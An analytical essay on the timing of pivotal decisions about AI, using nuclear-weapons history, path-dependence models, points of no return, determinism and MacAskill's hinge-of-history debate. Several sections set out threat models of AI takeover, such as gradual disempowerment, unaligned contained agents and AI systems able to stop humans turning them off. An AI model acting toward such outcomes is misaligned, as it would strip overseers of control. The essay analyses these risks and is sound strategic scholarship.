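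For AI, one source of separate junctures is that different uses of it may arrive at different times. The research organisation Forethought takes up this possibility in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), and sketches three paths:

- In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI changes little until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence. Institutions then face it in roughly their present form.
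- In a "turbocharged economy", AI speeds up business and research first. Some people get extremely rich, many lose their jobs, and governments may struggle to keep up. The intelligence explosion comes later, in a world with different people in charge.
- In "epistemics first", AI changes how people find information and make decisions before it does anything more dramatic. If this goes well, people meet the later challenges with much better forecasts and better ways of reaching agreement. If it goes badly, their assistants have been misleading them for years.

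The order affects what is worth doing now. Preparing to automate safety research seems especially useful on the silent path. In a turbocharged economy, people would need legal arrangements for AI agents of roughly human ability, and proposals that need strong political support might be more likely to succeed. Forethought also thinks people may be able to change the order. For example, a funder could pay for better forecasting tools so that they are ready before the most dangerous systems.

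Forethought suspects that people today have more leverage over the early transformations than over the late ones. Only people alive before the first transformation can work on it, whereas later ones will get attention from many more people and perhaps from huge numbers of AI systems. Early changes are also easier to predict. This argument would hold even if the later decisions were more important. Forethought acknowledges that the argument is limited because some late problems need early preparation and the first changes to arrive will tend to be small.

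The periods would probably be less separate than they look in the three paths. In a footnote, Forethought says that the transformations won't generally be discrete events and that several will often run in parallel. If the periods overlapped enough, clusters of decisions would be hard to tell apart from a steady stream.

Different groups can also face different junctures, as Hadshar suggested for governments and AI companies. The policy writer Leicht gives a possible reason in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*. He expects a gap between the widespread deployment of disruptive AI systems and the arrival of superintelligence. During that gap, voters would have felt the effects of these systems, and governments would be much readier to take drastic measures, both good and bad. His argument isn't meant for readers who expect a rapid intelligence explosion, since they would expect hardly any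 gap.

An engineer's most important choice might be which behaviour to reward while training a model, well before most voters have heard of the model. A legislator's might come two years later, after AI has led to layoffs. The two still can't ignore each other, because a law that requires monitoring will achieve little if engineers have already built systems that nobody can monitor.

### Nuclear weapons from 1942 to 1968

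Nuclear weapons offer a test of these ideas, because the main decisions have known dates and people have had decades to see what followed.

| Date | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1942–45 | The United States builds the atomic bomb and drops two on Japan | One country has a working weapon |
| June–December 1946 | The United Nations debates an American plan for international control and fails to agree | Rival states build their own arsenals |
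| January 1950 | President Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb to continue | The first full test, in 1952, is about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb |
| August 1963 | The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | They go on testing underground |
| July 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature | Most countries promise not to acquire the weapons |

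The decision to start the Manhattan Project seems the obvious candidate for the most important one, since it determined which country got the bomb first. It's less clear that the project determined whether any country would get it, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and several countries had begun research by 1942. Without the project, the bomb might have arrived some years later, perhaps in another country. That would have made an enormous difference in 1945, but perhaps a smaller one by 1970.

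In 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a United States plan to put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international authority. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first, and also objected to losing its veto over punishments for violators. The two governments did not agree, so the episode may be an example of a critical juncture that passed without change. But it counts as one only if agreement was a real possibility, which many people doubt because the two governments trusted each other so little.

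The variance measure helps to weigh this doubt. If a decision has probability *p* of going one way and its two possible results differ in value by *D*, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)*D*². If the plan had a 5% chance of success, it was about a fifth as important as an evenly balanced decision with the same stakes. If its stakes were twice those of the balanced decision, it was about three-quarters as important. A failed negotiation with poor prospects can therefore still have been one of the most important events of the period if enough depended on it.

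Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb may have mattered less than it seems. In October 1949 a committee of scientific advisers led by Robert Oppenheimer recommended against an all-out effort to build the bomb. But Soviet scientists had already started work on their own, and in 1953 they tested a device that used some of the same physics. American restraint might have delayed the weapon or only changed which side had it first.

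The treaties of the 1960s were more modest, and they partly worked. The test ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, although France and China refused to sign and both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before. In March 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped keep the number low, along with American security guarantees and the cost of building a bomb.

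The years from 1942 to 1946 probably settled more than any later period, because they left nuclear weapons under the control of rival states. At the end of 1946 the United States had nine bombs. By 1963 it had about 28,000, and the negotiators in Moscow were discussing where to test them. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments and given them a second chance, but their options were much narrower by then. People who benefited from building more weapons had also become more powerful. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that the success of the Manhattan Project helped create the military–industrial complex.

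But none of the five decisions settled whether there would be a nuclear war. That has depended on choices made in every year since 1945, including a few days in 1962 when war might easily have broken out. The case therefore fits a pattern of one very important early cluster, a less important one in the 1960s, and a long run of later decisions that could still outweigh both.

Nuclear weapons differ from AI in several ways. Governments built nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build the leading AI systems and sell them to the public. A state that forgoes advanced AI may give up a good deal of economic growth as well as a weapon, so its leaders would be less willing to accept a treaty than they would be for nuclear weapons, and more likely to regret it. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants, and seismologists can detect nuclear explosions. AI also depends on something scarce, advanced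 chips, but a finished model is a file that a thief can copy.

The most serious difference is that AI might replace voters, workers and diplomats, which nuclear weapons never did. In 1963 Kennedy and Khrushchev still commanded their own governments, which still depended on their citizens' work and consent, much as they had in 1946. If AI gradually takes over these roles, the people who want a second chance may no longer have the power to use it. The nuclear case is therefore better evidence that decisions come in clusters than that later clusters can make up for earlier failures.

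### A threshold nobody notices

The main objection to the view that important decisions are spread over decades is that a gradual process can still cross a threshold after which later decisions make hardly any difference. If nobody notices the threshold, people may go on debating and passing laws for years after crossing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself warns that the changes it describes might undermine the usual means of correcting course.

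The same work gives a simple example of how people might miss the threshold. In a model of automation based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, the share of tasks that only humans can do falls steadily to zero. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. A worker or finance minister who watched wages would see them rising for most of the period in which people could still act easily.

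The damage may also stay hidden until something else goes wrong. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the accumulation of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. The decisions that made society fragile would have come before that event and might have seemed routine at the time, even if a historian later dated the disaster to the event itself.

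An unnoticed threshold also makes repeated correction less reliable. Suppose the government that reviews its bad rule every five years has a 40% chance of fixing it at the first review, but that chance falls to 30%, 20% and 10% at the next three reviews and then to zero, because the companies that benefit from the rule have grown too powerful. The bad rule now has about a 30% chance of lasting for good, instead of 5%. The first two reviews provide more than four-fifths of the total chance of fixing it, so the first ten years matter most even though the reviews are spread evenly over 30.

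Jedlička replies that people are unlikely to accept this passively. He objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the resistance that disruptive technologies usually meet. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. Resistance can also begin before the harm does, because people react to what they expect AI to do. He uses the term "social singularity" for an abrupt break in society that the anticipation of advanced AI could cause.

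He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, may cope with job losses better than the United States, and the Chinese state can control deployment more tightly. If one country crossed a threshold, others could see what happened and decide not to cross it.

This reply makes an unnoticed slide into powerlessness seem less likely, especially in the economy, where people notice when they lose their jobs. It gives less reason to think they could stop it. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He expects AI companies and the people who depend on them to organise as well, and they would have more money. Resistance also worked in the past partly because employers and rulers needed the people who were resisting, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. Differences between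 countries help only if the cautious ones can remain cautious while others get richer and better armed.

The reply is also weaker for culture than for employment. Workers can strike on a particular date with a list of demands, but it's hard to say what people would protest against if AI systems had slowly changed what they read, whom they confide in and what they want. Some of them would also be fond of those systems.

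Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the proportion of widely read material that AI produces, and the complexity of legislation. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their project for testing AI agents into an early warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. These measures could show the direction of change, but they wouldn't show where the threshold is, which *Gradual Disempowerment* lists as an open question.

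## The view that the key decisions have already been made

If people can cross a threshold without noticing, they may have crossed one already. Someone who says it's too late to change how AI turns out could mean any of three things:

- Early technical and commercial choices set AI on its present course.
- The people who want to change that course have lost most of the influence they once had.
- The course was never open to choice, because physical limits and competition would have led to roughly the same place whatever anyone did.

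Only the claim about early choices puts decisive decisions in the past. People can lose influence while the important decisions still lie ahead, if others now make them. And if the course was never open, no decision about it has ever been important. The claim that the course was never open is also hard to reconcile with the claim about early choices, since showing that an early choice changed the course means showing that the course was open at the time.

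### How an early choice can last

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), describes an island where the first cars all arrive at about the same time and no law says which side of the road to use. Drivers don't care which side they use, but each side gets safer as more people choose it. For a while they use both. Then one side gets ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, and everyone else joins it. Nobody could have predicted the winner from the drivers' preferences, and the fact that it won doesn't show that it was the better side. Small payments to individual drivers probably wouldn't persuade them to switch to the other side.

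This happens because of *increasing returns*, which here means that an option becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Users may benefit from sharing a standard, or makers may improve a product as they gain experience with it. The effects of early chance events can then grow until they determine the outcome. Many technologies have diminishing returns instead, so the effects of early chance events tend to average out. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as it spreads because suitable dam sites become scarce.

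Railways are a real case with a lot of money at stake. The English engineer George Stephenson had worked on coal tramways near Newcastle whose rails were 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and he used the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. Most engineers since then have favoured a wider gauge. But a new line benefits from matching its neighbours, and a company almost never replaces all its track and trains at once. More than half of the world's railways now use Stephenson's gauge. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, notes that Stephenson's rivals for the Liverpool contract proposed 5 feet 6 inches, so railways around the world might look quite different if they had won.

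### An urn with two balls

A model from probability theory, the Pólya urn, shows how quickly a process like this can settle. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour. The balls could stand for projects that follow one of two approaches to AI, if each new project copies an existing one at random. In the long run the share of red balls settles at a value that, before the first draw, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%.

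The variance measure of importance is easy to apply to the urn. The final share of red is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. At every stage, the expected final share equals the current share. The first draw makes the urn either two-thirds or one-third red, which moves the expected share by 1/6 from 1/2. This accounts for a variance of 1/36, a third of the total. After two draws, the share of red is equally likely to be 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, so the two draws together resolve half of the variance. The first *n* draws resolve *n*/(*n* + 2) of it.

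| Draws so far | Balls in the urn | Uncertainty resolved | Extra red balls needed to make an evenly split urn two-thirds red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| 10 | 12 | 83% | 6 |
| 98 | 100 | 98% | 50 |

After ten draws, most of the outcome is settled, but no single draw settled it. The first draw accounts for a third, the second for a sixth, the third for a tenth, and the tenth for about 1.5%. Every draw follows the same rule, and there is no special moment when the outcome goes from open to settled.

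The last column shows how many extra red balls someone would have to add to make the urn two-thirds red. It would take only one at the start, but 50 once the urn held 100 balls. Late intervention still works in this model but takes far more resources, so a large government might still be able to change an outcome that a small research group no longer can.

However, increasing returns don't always make the earliest decisions the most important. In the model from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), a technology locks in only once its lead is large enough. In Puffert's version, half the users prefer technology A and half prefer B. Each user gets 10 points of benefit from their favourite or 8 from the other, plus one point for every ten earlier adoptions of the technology they choose. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, even users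 who prefer B choose A, and B never gains another user.

If a lead of 20 counts as decisive and users arrive in random order, each choice moves A's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points. The three-hundredth choice matters as much as the first if neither technology has yet reached that lead. The race lasts 400 choices on average, and choices stop mattering as soon as it ends. So evidence that AI has increasing returns wouldn't by itself show that the important choices came early. One would also need to know whether the process was more like the urn or this race, and how far along it was.

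Large swings would be some evidence that an urn-like process is at an early stage, because no single draw moves the share much once the urn is full. If one product release, such as ChatGPT's, can still change an entire industry's plans, the urn is probably not very full. But a release might also change companies' plans for a year without having any lasting effect.

### Whether people would correct a bad start

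The economist Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example of path-dependence. According to Puffert, David argued that QWERTY won because typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch-typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could hire typists trained on them, which gave more people a reason to learn QWERTY. Few people ever adopted the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s, even though experiments seemed to show it was much better.

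Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, replied that the experiments were dubious. The ergonomic studies they cited gave Dvorak at most a 2 to 6% advantage, and they argued that retraining typists would never pay for itself. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, puts QWERTY's disadvantage at about 10%. Liebowitz and Margolis did not address David's explanation of how QWERTY won, so their reply is stronger on how much harm the keyboard does than on whether chance selected it.

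They also had a more general objection. In another of Arthur's examples, technology A gives 10 points to its first user and B gives only 4, but B improves three times as fast and would overtake A after 30 adoptions. If each person considers only their own benefit, they all choose A, and B never gets started. Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that people can look ahead. The supplier of B could sell below cost at first and raise the price later, and users could coordinate. They divided path-dependence into three degrees:

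- In first-degree cases, history selects one outcome, but it is no worse than the others.
- In second-degree cases, people end up worse off than they might have been, but they could not have known this in time or could not have fixed it at a reasonable cost.
- In third-degree cases, people end up worse off although they could have avoided or fixed the problem at a cost worth paying.

Liebowitz and Margolis thought third-degree cases were very unlikely and said nobody had demonstrated one. This matters a lot for their main concern, whether markets fail, but much less for when the important decisions about AI are made. Second-degree path-dependence would be enough to give an early decision lasting importance, because an early mistake would be too expensive to correct.

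Their point about foresight does matter for AI, because companies now know about increasing returns and deliberately compete for an early lead. In the contest between video recorder formats, JVC shared its VHS system with several large competitors, while Sony launched Betamax without major partners. Sony also chose a smaller cassette, which at first couldn't hold a whole American football game. Both companies made these choices knowing that a standard might be at stake, but they couldn't foresee which features would matter most. If people made decisive early choices about AI, they may likewise have had some idea that the choices were important, with little understanding of why.

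Of the cases Puffert discusses, nuclear reactors may be the closest to AI. The dominant light-water design came from submarines. Governments rushed it into civilian use during the Cold War to demonstrate peaceful uses of nuclear technology, and engineers' experience with it then made it the sensible choice for each new reactor. The economist Robin Cowan argued that other designs might have been better if they had received as much development. AI companies have likewise built up chips, software and skills around one family of methods, and a safer approach starting from nothing today would have to compete with all of that. But nobody knows whether equal effort would have produced a safer approach. If it wouldn't have, the early choice of methods could be very hard to reverse even though it wasn't very important.

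Some early choices also last only until other people change the conditions that protect them. British railways used small, inefficient coal wagons until the middle of the 20th century, although larger ones would have cut operating costs by about 56%. Most of the savings would have come only after railways had replaced a large proportion of the wagons, and the law required them to carry old wagons or compensate the owners. A solution followed quickly once the government had nationalised the railways and the mines. Similarly, farmers find it hard to rely on predatory insects while their neighbours spray chemicals, so whole districts stay with one method, but new pests or resistance to a pesticide have sometimes led them to change. AI methods change much faster than track gauges, so a new method might also reopen choices that now look settled.

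### Losing influence years before a takeover

People could also be too late because they have lost the ability to affect decisions that somebody else has yet to make. In his post on the point of no return, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in October 2020, Kokotajlo gave three scenarios in which a group reaches that point before AI systems have political control of the world:

- A superhuman AI agent is still safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. The outcome is settled even if AI systems take years to conquer the world.
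- Many weaker AI systems have spread through the economy, and their capabilities are improving much faster than safety techniques. They make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing development or keeping them out of powerful positions.
- AI isn't very capable except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that governments and AI projects can't take the risk seriously. Alternatively, the people worried about AI have fallen out with one another or become worse at finding the truth.

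In the scenario with the contained agent, the period between losing influence and losing control could be quite short. The other two scenarios better show that someone could act too late even while AI was still fairly weak. The scenario about money and politics can also be checked against events. By 2026, researchers at leading companies were openly calling for a slowdown, so political opposition had not made the idea impossible to discuss. That is weak evidence that people still had influence, because a call for a slowdown may achieve nothing.

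Kokotajlo compares his view with a remark by the philosopher Toby Ord about existential risks, which threaten humanity's whole future. Ord said that people should focus on the time when they can still act, and gave climate change as an example. Kokotajlo adds that influence might disappear gradually over several years, and that the loss might have begun years ago.

### The falling ball

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. For example, when it becomes too late to stop a dropped ball from hitting the ground depends on what is available to stop it. The ball gains 9.8 metres per second of speed each second, so a net that can stop it at speeds up to 9.8 metres per second has to catch it within one second. A net that can stop it at twice that speed allows two seconds. It would be odd to work out the point of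 no return first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

The commenter also doubted that influence over something as complicated as AI would disappear at any identifiable moment. A pessimist could say that people lost some of their chance when OpenAI was founded, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. On this view, a single date for the point of no return is at best a rough summary of many small losses.

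Kokotajlo mostly agreed. He replied that he had always meant "point of no return" relative to a particular group, and that he measured the loss against the group's current influence. The group may have had far more influence five years earlier, but its point of no return comes when it loses most of what it still has.

This definition suits someone making plans, who can use only the influence they have left, but it describes history badly because the baseline moves as influence declines. If a group's influence falls from 100 in 2015 to 20 in 2020 and 4 in 2025, and the group defines its point of no return as the loss of four-fifths of its present influence, then in 2015 it would correctly have dated that point to 2020, and in 2020 it would have dated it to 2025. The group can never say that the point has passed, even after losing 96% of its original influence. Anyone who claims that people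 are already too late therefore has to specify the earlier date they are comparing with and the means of influence they have in mind.

The point of no return may also depend on which means of influence are available. In the discussion under the post, one person thought that only a popular movement could overcome opposition from companies and academics. Another wanted to keep the issue out of mainstream politics, where one-sided campaigns drive out careful solutions. If public campaigning is ruled out, the point of no return may come much earlier. Another commenter observed that people may have less influence over AI each year but may also know more about how to use it. For example, someone in 1960 had a great deal of time to influence AI but hardly any idea of what would help.

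*AI Timelines and Points of No Return* distinguishes two points of no return. The "hard" one comes when AI systems can prevent humanity from turning them off. At the "soft" one, people could still turn them off in theory, but there is no longer enough geopolitical will to do it. This might happen because the systems are too deeply involved in the economy, the armed forces or people's romantic lives. Users' attachment to a model can already affect a company's decisions, as when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and then brought it back for paying customers.

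A reader objected that political will comes and goes, so its absence can hardly be a point of no return. This seems right for ordinary unpopularity, since a policy that no government would consider this year may pass after an accident. The essay's author meant a more permanent situation, in which AI had captured institutions so thoroughly that no independent will to govern remained. It would be hard to tell the two apart from a few years of inaction, because governments would do nothing in either case. The difference would become clear only when an event that ought to change people's minds produced no response.

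### Whether someone else would have made the same choice

*Technological determinism* is the idea that technology develops largely according to its own logic and shapes society accordingly. Scholars mostly use the term as a criticism. The strongest form of the idea relies on competition between groups, not on machines forcing anyone to do anything. The political scientist Allan Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition forces people to adopt new technology, even if, as opponents of determinism like to say, technology merely opens a door. Many groups may ignore a new technology, but if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group.

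The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the whole economy, take this view much further in an essay called "The future of AI is already written". They argue that people discover technologies in roughly the order set by physics and incentives, whatever anyone chooses. According to Luke Drago's summary for the Cosmos Institute, they also claim that full automation is inevitable and desirable.

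One way to judge such claims is to ask whether someone else would soon have made the same decision if the person who made it had refused. Suppose a company is equally likely to build a system or not, and if it refuses, there is a 90% chance that a rival builds the same thing. The company's choice then changes the chance that the system exists by only 10 percentage points, instead of the 100 it would without the rival. Under the variance measure, which squares such differences, this makes the choice a hundredth as important. If the chance of a substitute were 50%, the choice would be a quarter as important.

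The answer depends on how one describes the decision. If Stephenson had refused to build a railway between Liverpool and Manchester, someone else would surely have built one, since other engineers were competing for the contract. But they would have used a different gauge, so only the railway passes the determinist's test. Competition tends to determine the features that give users an advantage over people who lack them, such as fast transport. It has much less influence on a feature like gauge, where most of the benefit comes from using the same one as everybody else. Determinism and path-dependence can therefore both be true of the same technology.

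A decision can also matter because it changes when a system is built. If a rival would have built the same system two years later, the original decision still determined what the world was like when the system arrived. Two years might be enough for a government to pass a law or for researchers to find a serious flaw. Someone who thinks the technology is inevitable can therefore consistently think that its timing is important. Mechanize's founders presumably do, since they are working to speed up automation.

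A harder problem for complete determinism is that the test considers one decision-maker at a time. If any one of ten companies would build a system even if the others refused, no single refusal matters, but an enforceable agreement among all ten still could. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit accuses Mechanize of ignoring this possibility. He grants that humanity isn't very coordinated at present, but says this could change, and that a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop. Dafoe's mechanism leaves room for such a choice, because the pressure to adopt comes from groups that are free to go ahead alone. It is unclear whether governments can reach and enforce such an agreement, and the failed 1946 talks on controlling the atomic bomb are a discouraging precedent.

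Drago offers another way to steer, which is to develop a better alternative. He wants transformative AI that "keeps the future human", which he compares to renewable energy. This would be easier than a ban if the alternative were also good business, since competition would then help it spread. If it were noticeably less profitable than replacing workers, Dafoe's argument would apply in full.

People can be sympathetic to determinism without sharing Mechanize's optimism. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, says the way a society produces things substantially predicts what it will be like, and gives the irrigation that rice needs as an example. But Keller complains that Mechanize offers no argument that a highly automated world would be good by default. If competition selects technologies because they help their users win, other people may not like the result.

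Some critics say that talk of inevitable AI deprives citizens of their power to choose. Dafoe replies that people who want to change history need an accurate idea of what they can change, so that they put their effort where it will last. Applied to AI, his argument suggests that one developer's refusal to build more capable systems would have little long-run effect if several others were close behind. The same goes for a safety rule that slows down only the developers who follow it, unless their rivals have to follow it too. By contrast, one company might be able to start a convention that puts no adopter at a disadvantage, such as a shared format for reporting dangerous behaviour, and others might still use it long after they had forgotten the reason for it.

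## The view that the largest decisions come later

The important decisions may also lie so far ahead that nobody alive today will make them. The philosopher Derek Parfit, by contrast, wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history". He argued that science and technology were changing the world faster than ever, and that people would soon be able to change themselves and their descendants as well. If they acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk in Oxford he added that there may be no other intelligent life in the observable universe, in which case people today could end a civilisation that might otherwise fill the galaxy and last for billions of years.

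Parfit states this claim in his books without really arguing for it. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) concluded that it is quite unlikely to be true. He accepts that the present is unusual in several ways, but he thinks that the most influential people probably haven't lived yet. The paper grew out of his forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019) and became a chapter of a 2022 book on Parfit's legacy. The comments under the forum post contain some of the best objections.

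### Influence per person

MacAskill's argument is about influentialness, which measures how much good people could do by spending a unit of resources directly, whether or not they do it. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do, and had a chance to talk him out of politics, would have been highly influential even if they had kept quiet. Influentialness also depends on what people know. A hunter-gatherer might by chance have had an opportunity to shape the whole human future, but MacAskill would call that moment pivotal, not influential, because the hunter-gatherer had no way of knowing about the opportunity and so couldn't have used it.

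Influentialness is measured per unit of resources, so it differs from the importance of the decisions people make at a given time. The 2019 post points out that the 20th century may have been more important than the 17th, but the world had about a fifth as many people in the 17th century, so a single altruist may have been able to do more then. If a future century had a million times as many people as this one, its decisions could matter far more than ours even though each person had less influence. Later people could also be more influential because they know more, even if their decisions are no more important than today's. An argument about influentialness is therefore only indirect evidence about when the largest decisions come.

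### Perils that end and values that last

MacAskill opposes two views on which the present is the hinge. The *time of perils* view, whose name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, holds that humanity can now destroy itself and hasn't yet learned to manage that power, but that the danger will pass within a few centuries, once people have become wiser or have settled other planets. The *value lock-in* view holds that someone will soon invent a technology that lets the people (or AI systems) in charge at the time keep their values in force indefinitely. The usual candidate is superintelligent AI, and MacAskill associates this view with Bostrom and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on the dangers of AI. It resembles the view that one short period ahead will decide everything, but it also takes in the very long future. Over a million years, almost all the important decisions would be made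 around now.

The time of perils view depends on the perils ending. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) shows why with a model from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Suppose every century of human life has the same value *v*, and humanity has the same chance *r* of dying out in each century. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is the value of only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, and of 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

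Suppose someone can reduce this century's risk by a tenth, without affecting later risks. If the risk is 20%, this raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries (this one and the four expected to follow). If the risk is 2%, it raises the chance of survival by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50 centuries. The expected gain is a tenth of a century in both cases. When the risk is higher, reducing it by a tenth adds more to the chance of survival, but the expected future is shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly.

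The result changes if the risk falls later. With a risk of 20% per century during the perils, Thorstad calculates the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, in centuries of human life:

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

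Reducing the risk now is very valuable only if the perilous period is short and the risk after it is very low. If the period lasts 50 centuries, what happens afterwards hardly matters, because humanity has almost no chance of surviving that long.

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so sharply. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how this would reduce the risk a hundredfold or more. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at only about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. Economists can argue that richer societies will spend more on safety, but every country would rather leave the expense to others. In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI might end the perils by putting civilisation under a single body able to manage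 the risks. This possibility matters more than the others for decisions about AI. It would also probably be a case of lock-in, so someone who expects AI to end the perils this way holds both of the views that MacAskill opposes.

### A prior of 1 in 100 million

MacAskill first argues that the hinge claim is unlikely before anyone looks at the evidence. He uses the *self-sampling assumption*, the principle that people should start by treating themselves as random members of the population. For example, Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a Scot who knows nothing else should put their chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland at 100 in 5.4 million.

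His precise version of the hinge claim is that people today are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. "Among the most influential" could mean the top million. If 100 trillion people are still to come, which is one of his more cautious figures, the prior probability that a given person is among that million is 1 in 100 million. He estimates that if humanity settled just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people would be still to come, which would lower the prior to 1 in a million trillion.

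Evidence can overcome a low prior, and the *Bayes factor* measures how strong the evidence has to be. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. A prior of 1 in 100 million means odds of about 1 to 100 million, and a posterior of 1 in 10 means odds of 1 to 9, so the Bayes factor has to be about 11 million. MacAskill rounds this to 10 million. (A footnote in the paper, which MacAskill left unchanged in the published chapter, gives the formula for the posterior odds instead. The figure of 10 million only makes sense on the standard definition, which the 2019 post uses.)

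For comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3. It would take about 15 independent trials like this, with results in the same direction, to reach 11 million. MacAskill says that the arguments for the two views he opposes are informal and are not based on data or, in general, on extrapolating trends. This is less true in 2026, because forecasters now have years of measurements of what AI systems can do. Those measurements show that AI is improving quickly, but the hinge claim also depends on the results being permanent, which nobody has measured.

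MacAskill also calls the claim that we live at the most influential time ever "fishy". Any particular jumbled order of a pack of cards is extremely unlikely but gives no reason to doubt that the dealer shuffled, whereas if the cards come out in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that the dealer didn't. Similarly, people who conclude that their own time is the most influential should suspect their reasoning. Events around them are vivid, and those who want more done about extinction have a motive to believe that the danger is great. Li Si, a statesman of ancient China, urged his ruler to conquer the rival states at once, saying that this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

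The 2019 post quantifies this suspicion. People at the true hinge would almost certainly see signs of it, but so might people at the birth of Christianity, during the Reformation or in the world wars. If people in even one of the past hundred centuries would have had evidence that seemed strong, such evidence has a Bayes factor of at most about 100. That would raise a prior of 1 in 100 million to only 1 in a million.

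### Whether the prior should be so low

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present was the hinge because humanity might not survive it. Mogensen points out that MacAskill's version assumes that humanity does survive and goes on to have an astronomical population. Anyone who knew that this version was true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

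One could instead assume only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. The prior is then much higher, because the correct calculation averages the probability over the possible populations rather than using the average population. For example, suppose there is an even chance of 10 billion or 100 trillion future people. The probability of being in the top million is 1 in 10,000 in the small future and 1 in 100 million in the large one, so the prior is about 1 in 20,000. Using the average population of about 50 trillion would wrongly give 1 in 50 million. In Mogensen's example, a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last makes the prior at least 1 in 77,000.

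In a correction to the 2019 post, MacAskill wrote that he had meant the combined claim that this is both the most influential century and one with an enormous future ahead. The prior for that claim does stay low, because nearly all of Mogensen's increase comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. But MacAskill's own definition of influence counts what people could have done, so a generation that could have prevented its own extinction but didn't was enormously influential. The combined claim excludes that generation, so Mogensen seems right about extinction. Mogensen's argument helps the lock-in view less, because values could be locked in for a very large future population.

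Toby Ord, in a comment on the 2019 post, rejected the idea that every time is equally likely to be the hinge. He thinks the probability should decline over time, because an early extinction or lock-in of values would prevent any later one. Under Laplace's law of succession, a standard rule, something that hasn't happened in *n* periods has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is roughly 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers to count people instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so the chance becomes about 5%, or 2.5% under a slightly different rule that he favors. Fairly ordinary evidence could then raise it above 10%.

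MacAskill compared this to pulling a rabbit out of a hat. The rule gives very different results depending on whether the count starts with the first mammals, the first humans or the industrial revolution. It also gives strange results for other superlatives. For example, the first person ever to live would have had to put their chance of being the strongest person in history at 50%. And if only three people were ever going to live, the rule's probabilities that each was the most influential would add up to 3/4, when they should add up to 1 because one of the three has to be.

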